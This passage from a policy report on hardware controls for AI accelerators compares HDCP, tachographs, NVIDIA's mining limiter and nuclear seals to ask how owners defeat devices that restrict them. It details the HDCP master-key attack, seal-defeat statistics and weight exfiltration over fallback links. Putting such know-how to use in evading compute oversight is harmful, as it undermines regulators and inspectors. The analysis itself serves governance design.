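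When the device fails, a simple backup circuit could keep the link running at reduced speed. This doesn't help an honest training run much, because the other accelerators still wait for the one on the slow link. It would work better for the link that carries answers to customers, which nacicankaya estimates at less than 1 Gb/s for the whole 256-GPU unit. However, a 1 Gb/s link can send out 1 TB of model weights in a little over two hours. Cloudswit.ch describes a related approach in which the switch passes only selected addresses and types of traffic when the inspection devices fail, but doesn't check what the packets contain.

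When the device fails, the link could stay open while a separate recorder logs the time of the failure and how much data crossed. NIST recommends that firewalls alert administrators when someone changes or disables the rules, and when the firewall restarts. For a device on an AI chip, the record would also have to go to an inspector, and the recorder would need its own power so that one fault couldn't disable both it and the device. A record could expose a forbidden training run that lasts for weeks, which helps if the inspector can stop the run before it finishes, but it can't undo the theft of a key, which takes a fraction of a second.

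## What happened when HDCP turned link encryption against the equipment's owner?

Since the early 2000s, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) has encrypted video on the cable between a player and a screen so that nobody can record it on the way. The person most likely to try is the customer, who owns the player, the cable and the screen. HDCP is therefore a constraining device, and the customer may want it to fail, just as an AI company may want the device on its chips' links to fail. Manufacturers build HDCP into the player and the screen rather than selling it as a separate box, and people remove the encryption by inserting a device between the two.

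Intel developed HDCP to close a gap in the film studios' copy protection. Discs and broadcasts were already encrypted, but a player has to decrypt them, and without HDCP it would send a perfect digital copy down the cable. An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC, issues the keys and sells the licences.

### Keys, handshake and revocation list

Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) describes the first version. Each device receives 40 secret numbers, each 56 bits long, and a public vector, a string of 40 zeros and ones that always contains 20 of each. When someone connects a player to a screen, the two devices carry out a handshake:

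1. The player sends its public vector and a random number, and the screen replies with its own public vector.
2. The player checks that the screen isn't on a list of revoked devices.
3. Each device uses the other's public vector to select 20 of its own secret numbers, and adds them up. If both have genuine keys, the two totals are equal and become the shared key, which never crosses the cable.
4. The screen returns a 16-bit value calculated from the shared key. A screen without the right key would guess this value about once in 65,536 attempts.
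5. The player starts sending encrypted video and asks for a new value every two seconds. If the answer is wrong or late, the player treats the link as unauthenticated.

HDCP fails closed. An amplifier or splitter between the player and the screen has to report the public vector of every device behind it so the player can check them all.

The revocation list is for devices whose secret numbers have leaked. If a pirate extracts the numbers from one television and builds them into a recorder, the licensing company can add that television's public vector to the list. The company signs the list and distributes it with films. Players refuse to send protected video to any device with that vector. Other televisions have different keys and keep working.

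### Why 40 keys reveal all the others

The two totals match because the licensing company calculates every device's secret numbers from one master secret, a square grid of numbers. Suppose the grid has only two rows and two columns:

S = ((3, 1), (1, 4))

A device's secret numbers are the sum of the columns that its public vector selects:

| Device | Public vector | Secret numbers |
|---|---|---|
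| A | (1, 0), which selects the first column | (3, 1) |
| B | (1, 1), which selects both columns | (4, 5) |

To talk to B, device A adds up those of its own secret numbers that B's public vector selects. The vector selects both, giving 3 + 1 = 4. Device B does the same with A's vector, which selects only the first of B's secret numbers, also 4. The results always agree because S is symmetric, so a·(Sb) = b·(Sa) for any public vectors a and b.

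Someone who opens both devices and reads their secret numbers can work out the whole master secret, S. A's numbers are the first column of S, and subtracting them from B's gives the second column, (4, 5) − (3, 1) = (1, 4). The attacker can then invent a device C, with public vector (0, 1) and secret numbers (1, 4), that works with both A and B. The attacker can also calculate the key shared by any two devices after watching them exchange public vectors.

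The real grid has 40 rows and 40 columns, so an attacker needs about 40 devices instead of two. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, described this attack in 2001. The devices' public vectors have to be independent enough to determine the whole grid. In the paper's simulations, 40 random devices were enough about 30 percent of the time, and 50 were 99.9 percent of the time. Devices reveal their public vectors freely, so an attacker can check that a set will work before opening any of them. An ordinary computer can then calculate the master secret in seconds.

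An attacker could get the keys by taking apart 40 devices or 40 video programs, or by buying them. Under the licence, a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000. Crosby and colleagues write that the authority "sells a large portion of its master secret to every HDCP licensee".

The attack also makes the revocation list useless, because a forged device can have any of about 138 billion valid public vectors. If the licensing company revokes one, the forger picks another. Signing the public vectors wouldn't have helped much. It would have stopped attackers from inventing new devices, but they could still have copied existing ones and decrypted what they recorded.

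The cryptographer Rolf Blom had described a scheme very similar to HDCP's in the early 1980s and warned that users could break it by pooling their keys. Crosby and colleagues thank Intel and its subsidiary for pointing them to Blom's work, so the company knew of it by 2001 at the latest. The designers had wanted HDCP to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip. Crosby and colleagues estimated that a design with standard cryptography would have needed just under 30,000.

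They also report that another cryptographer, Niels Ferguson, found weaknesses in HDCP but did not publish them because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law against circumventing copy protection. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote in Freedom to Tinker's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) that, as far as he could tell, the 2001 paper had not changed Hollywood's approach to the next generation of television.

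### The leak and what people built with it

In September 2010, someone posted the master key on the internet. The press reported it on 14 September, and Intel confirmed it two days later and said it was investigating how anyone could have obtained the key, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. The 2001 method would have been enough to obtain it.

Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* that the leak had removed both of HDCP's protections. Anyone could now decrypt what crossed a cable or make a device that passed as licensed. He expected little to change for consumers, because the large manufacturers would go on buying licences.

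An Intel spokesman said that to use the key, a pirate would have to make a computer chip, which he called difficult and costly (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Threatens to Sue HDCP Crack Users*). He also told Dark Reading that Intel did not believe software could do the job (*Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). Within two weeks, Rob Johnson, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, and Mikhail Rubnich had written software that decrypted high-definition video in real time on an ordinary PC (Mason 2010, HEXUS). The cipher is slow in software because it handles single bits, but their program processed many bits at once. A pirate would still have needed hardware to get the signal from the cable into the PC.

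The hardware was cheap as well. *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (Lomb and Güneysu, 2011) shows that a commercial circuit board with a reconfigurable chip, or FPGA, could carry out all of HDCP's cryptography. Tim Güneysu, of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, and his student Benno Lomb put the board between a Blu-ray player and a television, decrypted the video and sent it to an unprotected screen, according to the university's *Checkmate! RUB researchers outsmart copy protection HDCP* (2011). The materials cost about €200, and the work was a degree thesis. Güneysu thought the attack would be of little interest to pirates, who had simpler methods, but he saw a danger for government and military systems.

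Andrew Huang, an American hardware designer, instead used the master key to put a web page, such as a scrolling line of Twitter posts, on top of the television picture. He describes the small device that does this in bunniestudios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*. It sits on the cable, monitors the handshake and calculates the shared key. It then encrypts its own pixels with that key and swaps them for some of the original ones. The television decrypts everything normally and shows the combined picture.

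Huang's device never decrypts the film. He argues that it therefore doesn't circumvent copy protection in the legal sense, and that the master key has a legitimate commercial use. The device needs a licensed player at one end and a licensed screen at the other, because it can't create an HDCP link on its own.

The trick works because HDCP's first version encrypts each pixel but doesn't check whether anyone has changed it. Huang says this was deliberate. Video cables introduce many errors, and viewers don't notice even when one bit in 10,000 is wrong. A strict check would reject such a picture or require better cables. IPsec encryptors, by contrast, reject altered packets.

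### Strippers and lawsuits

A box that removes HDCP is called a stripper. The customer plugs it in between the player and the screen. It behaves like a licensed screen to the player and sends unencrypted video to the real screen. People could build strippers before the leak because every television already contained a chip that decrypts HDCP. In a comment on bunniestudios, a reader citing Huang's talk says that people had been building strippers from those chips.

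A pirate can use an HDCP stripper to record video, but many buyers just want their own equipment to work. Some own a good screen that is older than HDCP, or a projector with only analogue inputs. In the comments on Felten's articles, a man complains that his new 24-inch monitor does not show pictures from his cable box, and others describe waiting while their equipment repeats the handshake.

The DMCA doesn't have an exception for those customers' suppliers. It bans making, importing or selling a product if any one of three things is true: its main purpose is to circumvent protection, it has little other commercial use, or its seller markets it for circumvention. Courts can award damages, order a seller to stop and have the products seized. Warner Bros., the film studio, and Intel's licensing subsidiary relied on this law in three cases:

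- **Freedom USA:** About two years after the leak, they sued this American retailer over five products that convert HDMI, the usual digital video connection, to older kinds of video signal. Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices* reports that large shops such as Newegg had recently stopped listing the converters.
- **LegendSky:** On the last day of 2015, they sued the Chinese maker of the HDFury line. Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros.'s *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) lists 14 products, one of which could defeat version 2.2, then the newest. The plaintiffs say they tested three of the 14 and confirmed that they removed the encryption.
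- **Ace Deal:** This hardware shop agreed to pay $5.2 million and to stop selling such devices, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million*.

LegendSky had a better defence than Ace Deal. It said its products only weakened HDCP and didn't remove it, and it counter-sued for defamation and abuse of market power. No court decided whether weakening the encryption is legal, because the parties settled on confidential terms. HDfury's *From the Bottom to the Top*, the company's own account, says the disputed product later passed the licensing company's official tests and HDfury became an HDCP member. The lawsuit seems to have turned the best-known maker of HDCP strippers into a licensee, although the company has an interest in telling the story that way.

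### New cryptography and old televisions

HDCP 2 replaced the grid of numbers with standard cryptography. Each screen has its own pair of RSA keys, one public and one secret, and a certificate signed by the licensing company. The player checks the certificate, chooses a random secret and encrypts it with the screen's public key. The two then derive a key for encrypting the video with AES. Opening 40 screens now yields the keys of 40 screens and nothing else:

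| What the attacker has | Effect in the first version | Effect in HDCP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One screen's secret keys | Can pose as that screen until its revocation | The same |
| The keys of 40 well-chosen screens | Can decrypt any link and invent new devices | Can pose as those 40 until their revocation |
| The licensing company's central secret | Can decrypt any link and invent new devices | Can invent new screens, but can't decrypt a recording of two honest devices |

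The new version also had flaws. Matthew Green examined version 2.1 (*Reposted*, Cryptography Engineering, 2012) and found that players didn't have to prove their identity. An impostor could exploit this and a careless use of AES to recover the secret from someone else's earlier session. The researcher Martin Kaiser confirmed the problem on a Samsung television and a phone.

HDCP 2 also tries to stop people from sending video over the internet to a distant screen, by requiring the screen to answer within 7 milliseconds. A signal in fibre can travel about 700 km and back in that time. But the designers added a second form of the test for slow screens, and the messages used to select the form had no protection against tampering. Green showed that an attacker might get the player to use one form and the screen the other, which would let a screen on another continent answer in time. Alon Ziv,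 an engineer at the security company Discretix, had found this flaw earlier. Green published his article, withdrew it to give manufacturers time to repair their products, and reposted it about three weeks after it first appeared. By then the licensing company had fixed both problems in version 2.2.

These repairs couldn't help the televisions that people already owned. The newest players still had to work with screens that supported only the first version, so equipment makers sold converters that accept HDCP 2.2 and output the older version. Anyone with the leaked key can read the film on the older link. Version 2.2 lets a studio mark a film as too valuable for old links, and a licensed converter has to obey the mark. A converter that ignores it defeats the protection without breaking any of the new cryptography. Güneysu had predicted in 2011 that backward compatibility would preserve the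 weakness for years.

HDCP is still in everyday use. Its licensing company released version 2.3 in 2018. In 2025, Netflix required version 2.2 or later for its highest-resolution video but accepted older versions for lower resolutions. Cheap splitters that happen to remove the older encryption were still easy to buy.

### A failed lock or a useful legal tool

The first version of HDCP failed completely as a technical barrier. Researchers published the method of attack before most people owned an HDCP device, and nine years later the master key was public. But the failure may have made little difference to piracy, because the cable was never the easiest place to copy a film. Uncompressed high-definition video is about 370 MB per second, so a two-hour film copied from the cable takes up about 2.7 TB. Pirates who copied the disc got a much smaller file without losing quality.

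In Princeton CITP's *HDCP* (2006), Felten called HDCP "a hook on which to hang lawsuits" and concluded that it was never mainly about piracy. Under the DMCA, a studio can sue the maker of an unlicensed converter only if the converter defeats some protection, and weak encryption serves that purpose as well as strong encryption. On this view, 10,000 gates were enough to secure the legal right, and adding 20,000 more for stronger encryption would have given the studios nothing else they wanted. *dmca encourages bad security* (2006), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, drew the wider conclusion that the law gives companies a reason to choose cheap, weak protection.

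Later events fit this reading fairly well. Manufacturers kept buying licences after the leak, as Felten had predicted, and Digital Content Protection claimed more than 550 licensees at the end of 2015. The lawsuits removed some products from shops and cost one seller millions. But Felten admitted he had no proof of what the designers intended. An engineer who commented on his article thought it more likely that managers had cut the gate budget without understanding the effect on security, and Felten accepted that this was possible.

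Nobody has measured how much copying HDCP prevented. It probably stopped casual users who would have recorded unencrypted video from the cable, and it made other copying more expensive by requiring a special box. It also imposed costs on people who weren't copying anything. An anonymous commenter who claimed to develop HDMI products put the licence fees at $30,000 and the compulsory test at another $100,000, too much for a small firm with a new idea. Warner Bros.'s warnings were exaggerated. It told the court in 2015 that strippers for version 2.2 would discourage companies from releasing ultra-high-definition films, but the films became common even though the strippers appeared.

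Legal action would probably work less well on AI chips. The studios could sue shops that sold HDCP strippers because ordinary viewers can't build their own. A large AI company employs engineers who could build them in private, leaving no shop to sue. A government that circumvented the devices on its own chips would be out of reach of any court. Legal penalties would help only if inspectors first found the circumvention.

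### Which causes a chip control could avoid

The single master secret is the easiest mistake to avoid. Each guarantee processor could generate its own key pair inside the secure enclosure and keep the private key there, while the authority signs only the public key. Someone who opened one enclosure would then learn nothing about the others, as in HDCP 2. The authority's signing key would still be a central secret, and anyone who stole it could approve fake devices. Requiring signatures from several states would reduce that risk, as it would for software updates. The extra circuits that HDCP's designers refused to pay for would not be an obstacle, because 20,000 gates are a negligible part of an accelerator with billions of transistors.

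A chip control could also check for altered data, which HDCP doesn't do. Adding a cryptographic check value to each message would use some bandwidth. It wouldn't require better cables, because chip links need accurate transmission anyway. A wrong bit can spoil a calculation, while in video it would spoil only a pixel.

Backward compatibility is harder. Families keep a television for many years, and no studio could tell them to throw it away. An accelerator is useful for frontier AI for only a few years, so a regulator could set a date after which protected chips would not connect to older ones. Until then, unprotected accelerators would make up most of the world's supply, and AI companies would press for converters to link the two kinds. These converters would be the system's weakest point, as they were with HDCP. If regulators allowed them at all, the converters would need the same enclosure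 and rules as the chips.

Under any design, the owner will have physical possession of the devices. Accelerators are far fewer and more expensive than televisions, so each can have a better casing, and inspectors can count them. But a company with 100,000 accelerators can afford to destroy some to learn how to open them. At roughly $30,000 each, 40 would cost $1.2 million, a small part of the price of the cluster. The designers therefore have to assume that a determined owner will eventually extract some keys, and make sure that extracting the keys from 40 devices gains the owner no more than 40 times as much as extracting the key from one.

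A chip's owner lacks one way around encryption that a television's owner has. Video protected by HDCP must eventually appear on a screen for the customer to watch, and a camera can record it there. An accelerator doesn't have to show its owner the intermediate results it exchanges with other chips. If those results are readable only inside the enclosures, the owner has no equivalent of the screen to record, though the finished model and its answers still have to come out somewhere.

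## How have other devices that restrict their owners fared?

Lorry recorders and nuclear seals can show how well a device that restricts its owner works when someone checks on it, because police stop lorries and inspectors visit nuclear plants. Nobody inspects homes for HDCP strippers, so HDCP can't provide that evidence. NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining had no inspectors either, but it is the closest case to a control on AI chips because a chip maker imposed it on its own customers.

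### The lorry driver's recorder

A tachograph records a lorry's speed, distance and driving time. The European Union limits drivers' hours because tired drivers cause serious accidents, and it requires most heavy lorries to carry a tachograph. A sensor in the gearbox sends electrical pulses as the lorry moves, and a unit behind the speedometer turns them into speed and distance. Older units drew the results on a paper chart. Since 2006, units in new lorries have stored the data in their own memory and on a smartcard that identifies the driver.

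Ross Anderson, in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, reviewed the digital design for Britain's transport ministry in 1997 and 1998. He started from the fraud that inspectors already knew about, using a survey of 1,060 convictions:

| Offence | Drivers (854) | Operators (206) |
|---|---|---|
| False or swapped records, with no tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Interfering with the power, cable or sensor | 25% | 21% |
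| Interfering with the recording unit | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices | under 1% | under 1% |

Most offenders did not tamper with the equipment. In a common fraud called ghosting, two drivers set out from opposite ends of a long route, swap lorries halfway and insert new charts, so that each appears to have rested overnight. Inspectors caught even those who did tamper mainly by comparing the chart with other facts, such as the distance between two cities.

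The survey covers only what inspectors could prove. Six convictions involved radio-controlled devices, but Anderson reports that their use was becoming widespread. These devices let a driver falsify the speed from the cab and return the tachograph to normal when police appeared. An officer who measured a lorry's speed by radar and couldn't find the device had trouble getting a conviction, because the sealed tachograph contradicted the radar. A defeated control can therefore produce false evidence that protects the cheat. A guarantee processor that signs statements about training runs would do the same for an owner who had fooled it.

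Informed people in Britain thought that 5 to 10 percent of drivers offended persistently and about half did so occasionally. At some haulage firms, inspectors who looked closely found signs of past tampering on 20 to 40 percent of the vehicles. The penalties were a weak deterrent. The EU wanted inspectors to check 1 percent of tachograph charts, and a British court typically fined a driver £200 for falsifying one. At that rate, even if inspectors recognised every false chart they checked, the average fine per false chart would be £2. Britain exceeded the target, but checking 5 percent would raise the average to only £10.

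Tampering had become worse when electronic tachographs replaced mechanical ones, because drivers found electrical pulses easier to interfere with than the old rotating cable. Convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold. The EU later required the sensor to encrypt its pulses, which stopped drivers from altering them on the way to the recorder. Cheats then interfered with the sensor itself. Some used magnets, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, and others bought a box that imitated a gearbox, so the sensor encrypted false motion and the recorder accepted it. In 2008 an official at Britain's freight trade association told Commercial Motor that she knew of no pending case of digital tampering. In *Fiddler on the hoof*, Sherrington (2010) wrote that digital tachographs seemed as prone to fiddling as the old ones.

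The EU responded by requiring more sources of evidence. Lorries registered from 2012 need a second source of motion data. The "smart" tachograph, compulsory in new lorries since June 2019, also records satellite positions and can send data by radio from a moving lorry to a roadside officer, to help the officer choose which lorries to stop. The smart tachograph's rules, published by EU Monitor, set a 15-year life for each unit, partly because some older digital certificates never expired. A second smart version followed in 2023. The EU required lorries that work across borders to have older units replaced by August 2025, whereas HDCP's licensing company had no power to require the replacement of old televisions.

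Stronger enforcement may have done more than better equipment. Foreign drivers in Britain could once ignore a summons and go home. In March 2018 Britain let officers issue spot fines for past offences visible in the records, and fines rose nearly tenfold. Anderson had already noted that Britain enforced the rules tightly and had proportionally fewer fatal accidents involving heavy vehicles than any other member state, even though its drivers worked longer weeks. Roads and traffic differ between countries, so the comparison is only weak evidence that enforcement saved lives.

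Haulage firms also have their own reasons to keep tachographs working. Anderson reports that drivers could steal fuel worth up to 5,000 ECU (the euro's predecessor) per vehicle per year, and that almost a third of charts already went through computer systems that helped operators prevent this. But regulators gave drivers another reason to cheat when they connected the speed limiter to the tachograph, because tampering once could then both falsify the hours and raise the top speed. A guarantee processor that enforced many unrelated rules would similarly give its owner many reasons to attack it.

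### NVIDIA's limit on mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that NVIDIA could not supply enough to gamers. Miners earn rewards by running a repetitive calculation that graphics chips do well. NVIDIA designed its new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, to recognise Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* recounts that NVIDIA said the limit was "not just a driver thing", because it required a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the program that lets a computer use the card).

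NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060 lasted about three weeks. In mid-March, a test driver that NVIDIA had released for software developers removed the limit on some systems, letting the $329 card mine at full speed. An NVIDIA spokesman told TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* treats the episode as proof that such protection is only as strong as its weakest link. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but many websites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. The handshake between the driver and the card probably worked as designed, since the driver did come from NVIDIA.

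The limit also did not cover every currency. *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021) explains that some earlier reports of a hacked card were wrong because the miners were producing a different currency, Ravencoin. A control that detects one workload may not detect a similar one, and an AI company could redesign a training run more easily than miners could change a currency's rules.

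NVIDIA then sold revised cards that the leaked driver didn't unlock, and put the limit on other models. In August 2021 an independent mining program recovered about 70 percent of full speed, and in May 2022 software from the mining company NiceHash recovered all of it. So on the revised cards, the full limit held for about three months and a partial one for about a year. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, which removed the reason for the limit.

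NVIDIA controlled the chip, the firmware and the official drivers, which is more than most regulators would control, but it still couldn't recall a file it had released. A designer could reduce this risk by having the guarantee processor store a minimum version number and refuse older software, but the owner could avoid updates that raise the minimum.

### Seals and cameras in nuclear plants

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. Its inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas so they don't have to remeasure everything at each visit. A seal is supposed to show that someone has opened the container, not to stop them, so an attacker defeats it by opening the container and restoring or replacing the seal without the inspector noticing.

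Johnston and Garcia studied 94 kinds of seal at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and found a way to defeat every one (*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*). The laboratory counted 132 successful entries (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1997). *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the work to another 198 seals. The team eventually studied hundreds of seals, including at least 20 in nuclear use, and could defeat all 20 quickly with simple tools (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005, *Nuclear safeguards and security*).

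Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, give figures for 244 designs, 19 percent of which play a role in nuclear safeguards:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one person to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

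The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only about a quarter of a second to the time an attack took. Seventy-one specialists did no better than chance at detecting which packages a college student had tampered with by simple methods.

These times assume a practised attacker with undisturbed access to the seal, so they don't include the time needed to get into a guarded store. Johnston and Warner add that most of the attacks have cheap countermeasures, provided inspectors know what to look for and get hands-on training. In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, Johnston (2001) also thought that better seals or better use of them could change the result.

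The team also designed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from the start and erase it when someone opens the container. The attacker can't restore the secret because only the inspectors know it. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide it. One electronic prototype of an anti-evidence seal needed less than $8 of parts. The flexHEG enclosure would use the same principle to erase its keys. Johnston and Warner list battery life, false alarms and protecting the secrets among the remaining problems, all of which would affect a site with 100,000 enclosures.

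The IAEA can work with weak seals because they are only one of its measures (Johnston and Maerli, *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, 2003). Each state declares how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. If a seal looks suspicious or a camera has stopped, they can measure the material again. At some sites they use "dual containment and surveillance", two independent systems chosen so that one trick can't defeat both. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) mentions a new application at a dry storage facility in Brazil. The agency also checks more often where a state could make a weapon quickly, and it uses random selection.

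In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. The year before, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at such sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per site, so an average site had no inspector for roughly 350 days of the year. Yet even a poor device can help by giving inspectors a reason to visit. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) argues that what inspectors notice informally on site, and their conversations with staff, can be very valuable.

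In nuclear safeguards, the suspected cheat is a state, which owns the material and the building and has far more resources than a burglar. Johnston, Warner and colleagues call this a "backwards security problem". Inspectors are sometimes allowed only to watch while the state's staff attach or remove the seals. *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) concludes that seals and standard encryption don't protect monitoring data well enough under such conditions.

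A state can also openly stop cooperating. In December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors, and less than four years later it tested a nuclear weapon. The equipment made the breach obvious but could not prevent it. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran (IAEA, 2026). It had warned Iran by letter the month before that, without declarations and access, it could not conclude that declared material was still in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that attacks and threats made normal safeguards legally untenable. Later that year, an IAEA board text expressed concern that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA, 2026).

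### Custody, incentive and inspection

The table lists these devices alongside those from earlier sections. It also includes two smartcards that Anderson compares: the card that unlocks pay-TV channels and the SIM card in a phone.

| Device | Owner | Who has it in hand | What cheating earns the holder | Who inspects | What a discovered cheat loses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military encryptor | Army | Army | Nothing | The army itself | A soldier's career or liberty | Few known defeats, but much of the record is secret |
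| Company firewall | Company | Company | Nothing | Its own staff | A job, at most | Outsiders often break in |
| Data diode | Plant or agency | Plant or agency | Usually nothing | Its own staff | A job, or liberty if secrets leak | No known reversal; attackers go around it |
| HDCP | Viewer | Viewer | Copies, or use of an old screen | Nobody | Viewers, almost nothing; sellers, lawsuits | Failed technically |
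| Pay-TV card, 1990s | Broadcaster | Viewer | Free channels | Nobody | The card; forgers risk trial | Forgers kept pace with each new card |
| SIM card, 1990s | Phone company | Subscriber | Calls on someone else's account | The network, at each connection | The account | Mostly held |
| Mining limiter | Card buyer | Card buyer | Twice the mining speed | Nobody | Nothing | Failed within weeks, then again in stages |
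| Tachograph | Haulage firm | Driver | Longer hours, higher speed | Police and vehicle inspectors | A fine | Persistent fraud, partly contained |
| Nuclear seals and cameras | IAEA | State | A route to a weapon | IAEA, at intervals | Trust, trade, possibly peace | Weak alone; useful with inspection until a state refuses it |
| Device on AI chip links (proposed) | AI company | AI company | A larger or forbidden model | Nobody yet | Nothing agreed yet | Untested |

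Much of the table supports the claim that devices that restrict their owners work when backed by inspections and penalties, and fail when they are cheap, privately held and never inspected. HDCP, the pay-TV card and the mining limiter had no inspectors, and all three failed. Nuclear seals are no harder to defeat than many commercial seals, but they are part of a system that can detect missing material. Tachographs fall in between, because they are inspected regularly but the fines are too small to deter a dishonest firm.

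But the table has few cases, and they differ in more than inspection. Most states under safeguards probably don't want a nuclear weapon and would comply without seals. HDCP would have failed even with inspections of every home, because researchers needed the keys from only a few dozen devices to break it. North Korea cheated under inspection and faced sanctions for it, so even severe penalties don't stop every owner.

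SIM cards are the best counterexample. They are cheap and privately held, and nobody visits to inspect them, yet Anderson found that attacks on them had not become widespread by 1998. Forgers broke pay-TV cards, which used similar technology, so often that the British broadcaster BSkyB replaced all its cards about once a year. Each pay-TV card contained secrets common to the whole system, so anyone who opened one could make forgeries for mass sale, whereas a SIM card contains only one subscriber's secret. The phone company can also monitor how an account is used and cut it off.

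Anderson describes an American postage meter that worked in a similar way. It printed a digitally signed barcode with the date and the sender's and recipient's postcodes, so the post office could check letters in its own buildings and didn't have to catch the owner tampering with the meter. In both cases, the enforcer sees the result of using the device and can withhold a service that the owner needs. Visiting the premises is only one way to get this evidence, so the claim is too narrow. Devices also keep restricting their owners without visits if their output has to pass through the enforcer and breaking one unit doesn't break the rest.

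An AI company can train a model without any outside service and need not send the result through a regulator. SIM cards and postage meters are therefore better precedents for a link to customers than for the links between accelerators, where the regulator would have to rely on inspectors or records.

### Where a data centre falls

A data centre with 100,000 accelerators is most like a nuclear plant. It is large, expensive and uses an unusual amount of power, so inspectors could find it and count its chips. Its owner, like a state under nuclear safeguards, has skilled engineers and holds the equipment all year. A link device there would probably be as weak on its own as the nuclear seals, and its value would depend on who inspected it.

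The situation of a small group of accelerators in an ordinary office is closer to that of the mining limiter. Today the same is true even of large data centres, because no international inspectors visit them and no treaty sets a penalty.

Penalties could be much stronger than a lorry driver's fine. An owner who considers only money will cheat if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The accelerators in a 100,000-chip cluster cost about $3 billion, at roughly $30,000 each. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten and courts confiscated the whole cluster, cheating would be profitable only if it earned more than $300 million.

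If a seal fails at a nuclear plant, inspectors can measure the uranium again. An inspector who finds an open enclosure in a data centre can count the chips but can't tell from them what they computed last month. Data centres would also need more frequent visits. The IAEA's figures for 2024 come to about 2.3 checks per site, or one every five months, so a 90-day training run could start and finish between two checks. An inspector would need to visit at least every three months to be on site during such a run, and more often to stop it early.

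## Why has link security moved from separate boxes into chips?

Television makers build HDCP into a chip inside the set, whereas armies buy encryptors as separate boxes. Over the past twenty years, most encryption inside data centres has also moved into chips, first in network ports, then in network cards and processors, and recently in AI accelerators. Each move shortened the stretch of wire on which an eavesdropper could read plaintext.

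### From the network port to the accelerator

In 2006 the engineering body IEEE published MACsec, also called 802.1AE, which encrypts Ethernet traffic between two directly connected devices, such as two switches. It adds up to 32 bytes to each packet, about 2 percent of a full-size one. Equipment makers first put MACsec circuits in the small chip that drives each port, at speeds such as 1 and 10 Gb/s. Later they built the circuits into the switch chip itself, so data no longer crossed the circuit board between the two chips unencrypted. A company with such switches doesn't need a separate encryptor at each end of the cable. But each switch decrypts what it receives and encrypts it again for the next cable, so an intruder who takes over a switch can read all the traffic passing through it.

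IPsec and TLS avoid this problem when the two servers at the ends hold the keys. A server's processor can encrypt in software, but at very roughly 30 Gb/s per core, an 800 Gb/s link would occupy about 27 cores in each direction. Network card makers therefore added encryption circuits. NVIDIA's latest card, the ConnectX-9, speeds up IPsec and PSP, a newer protocol that NVIDIA uses to protect traffic between GPUs in different servers.

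A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with a computer on it. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 encrypts 400 Gb/s, and the BlueField-4, which has 64 processor cores, encrypts 800 Gb/s. Cloud companies want these cards because a customer who rents an entire server controls all the software on its main processor, so the rules that keep customers apart have to run somewhere else. Amazon has used its Nitro cards for this since 2017. Petrie and Aarne describe how Amazon moves security-sensitive work onto the card, which forms the boundary between one customer's virtual machines and another's.

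A Nitro card constrains the customer who rents the server. It works partly because Amazon keeps the server in its own building, where the customer can't touch the card. An AI company that owns its accelerators would have physical access to the card.

Data still crossed the PCIe link between the card and the processor in plaintext. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, note that PCIe analysers, which record everything on the link, are common tools for testing new chips. In about 2020 the group that maintains PCIe added Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts the traffic inside the chips at both ends and detects alterations. Both chips must support IDE, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass on the encrypted traffic. Links between accelerators were the last to get protection built into the chips.

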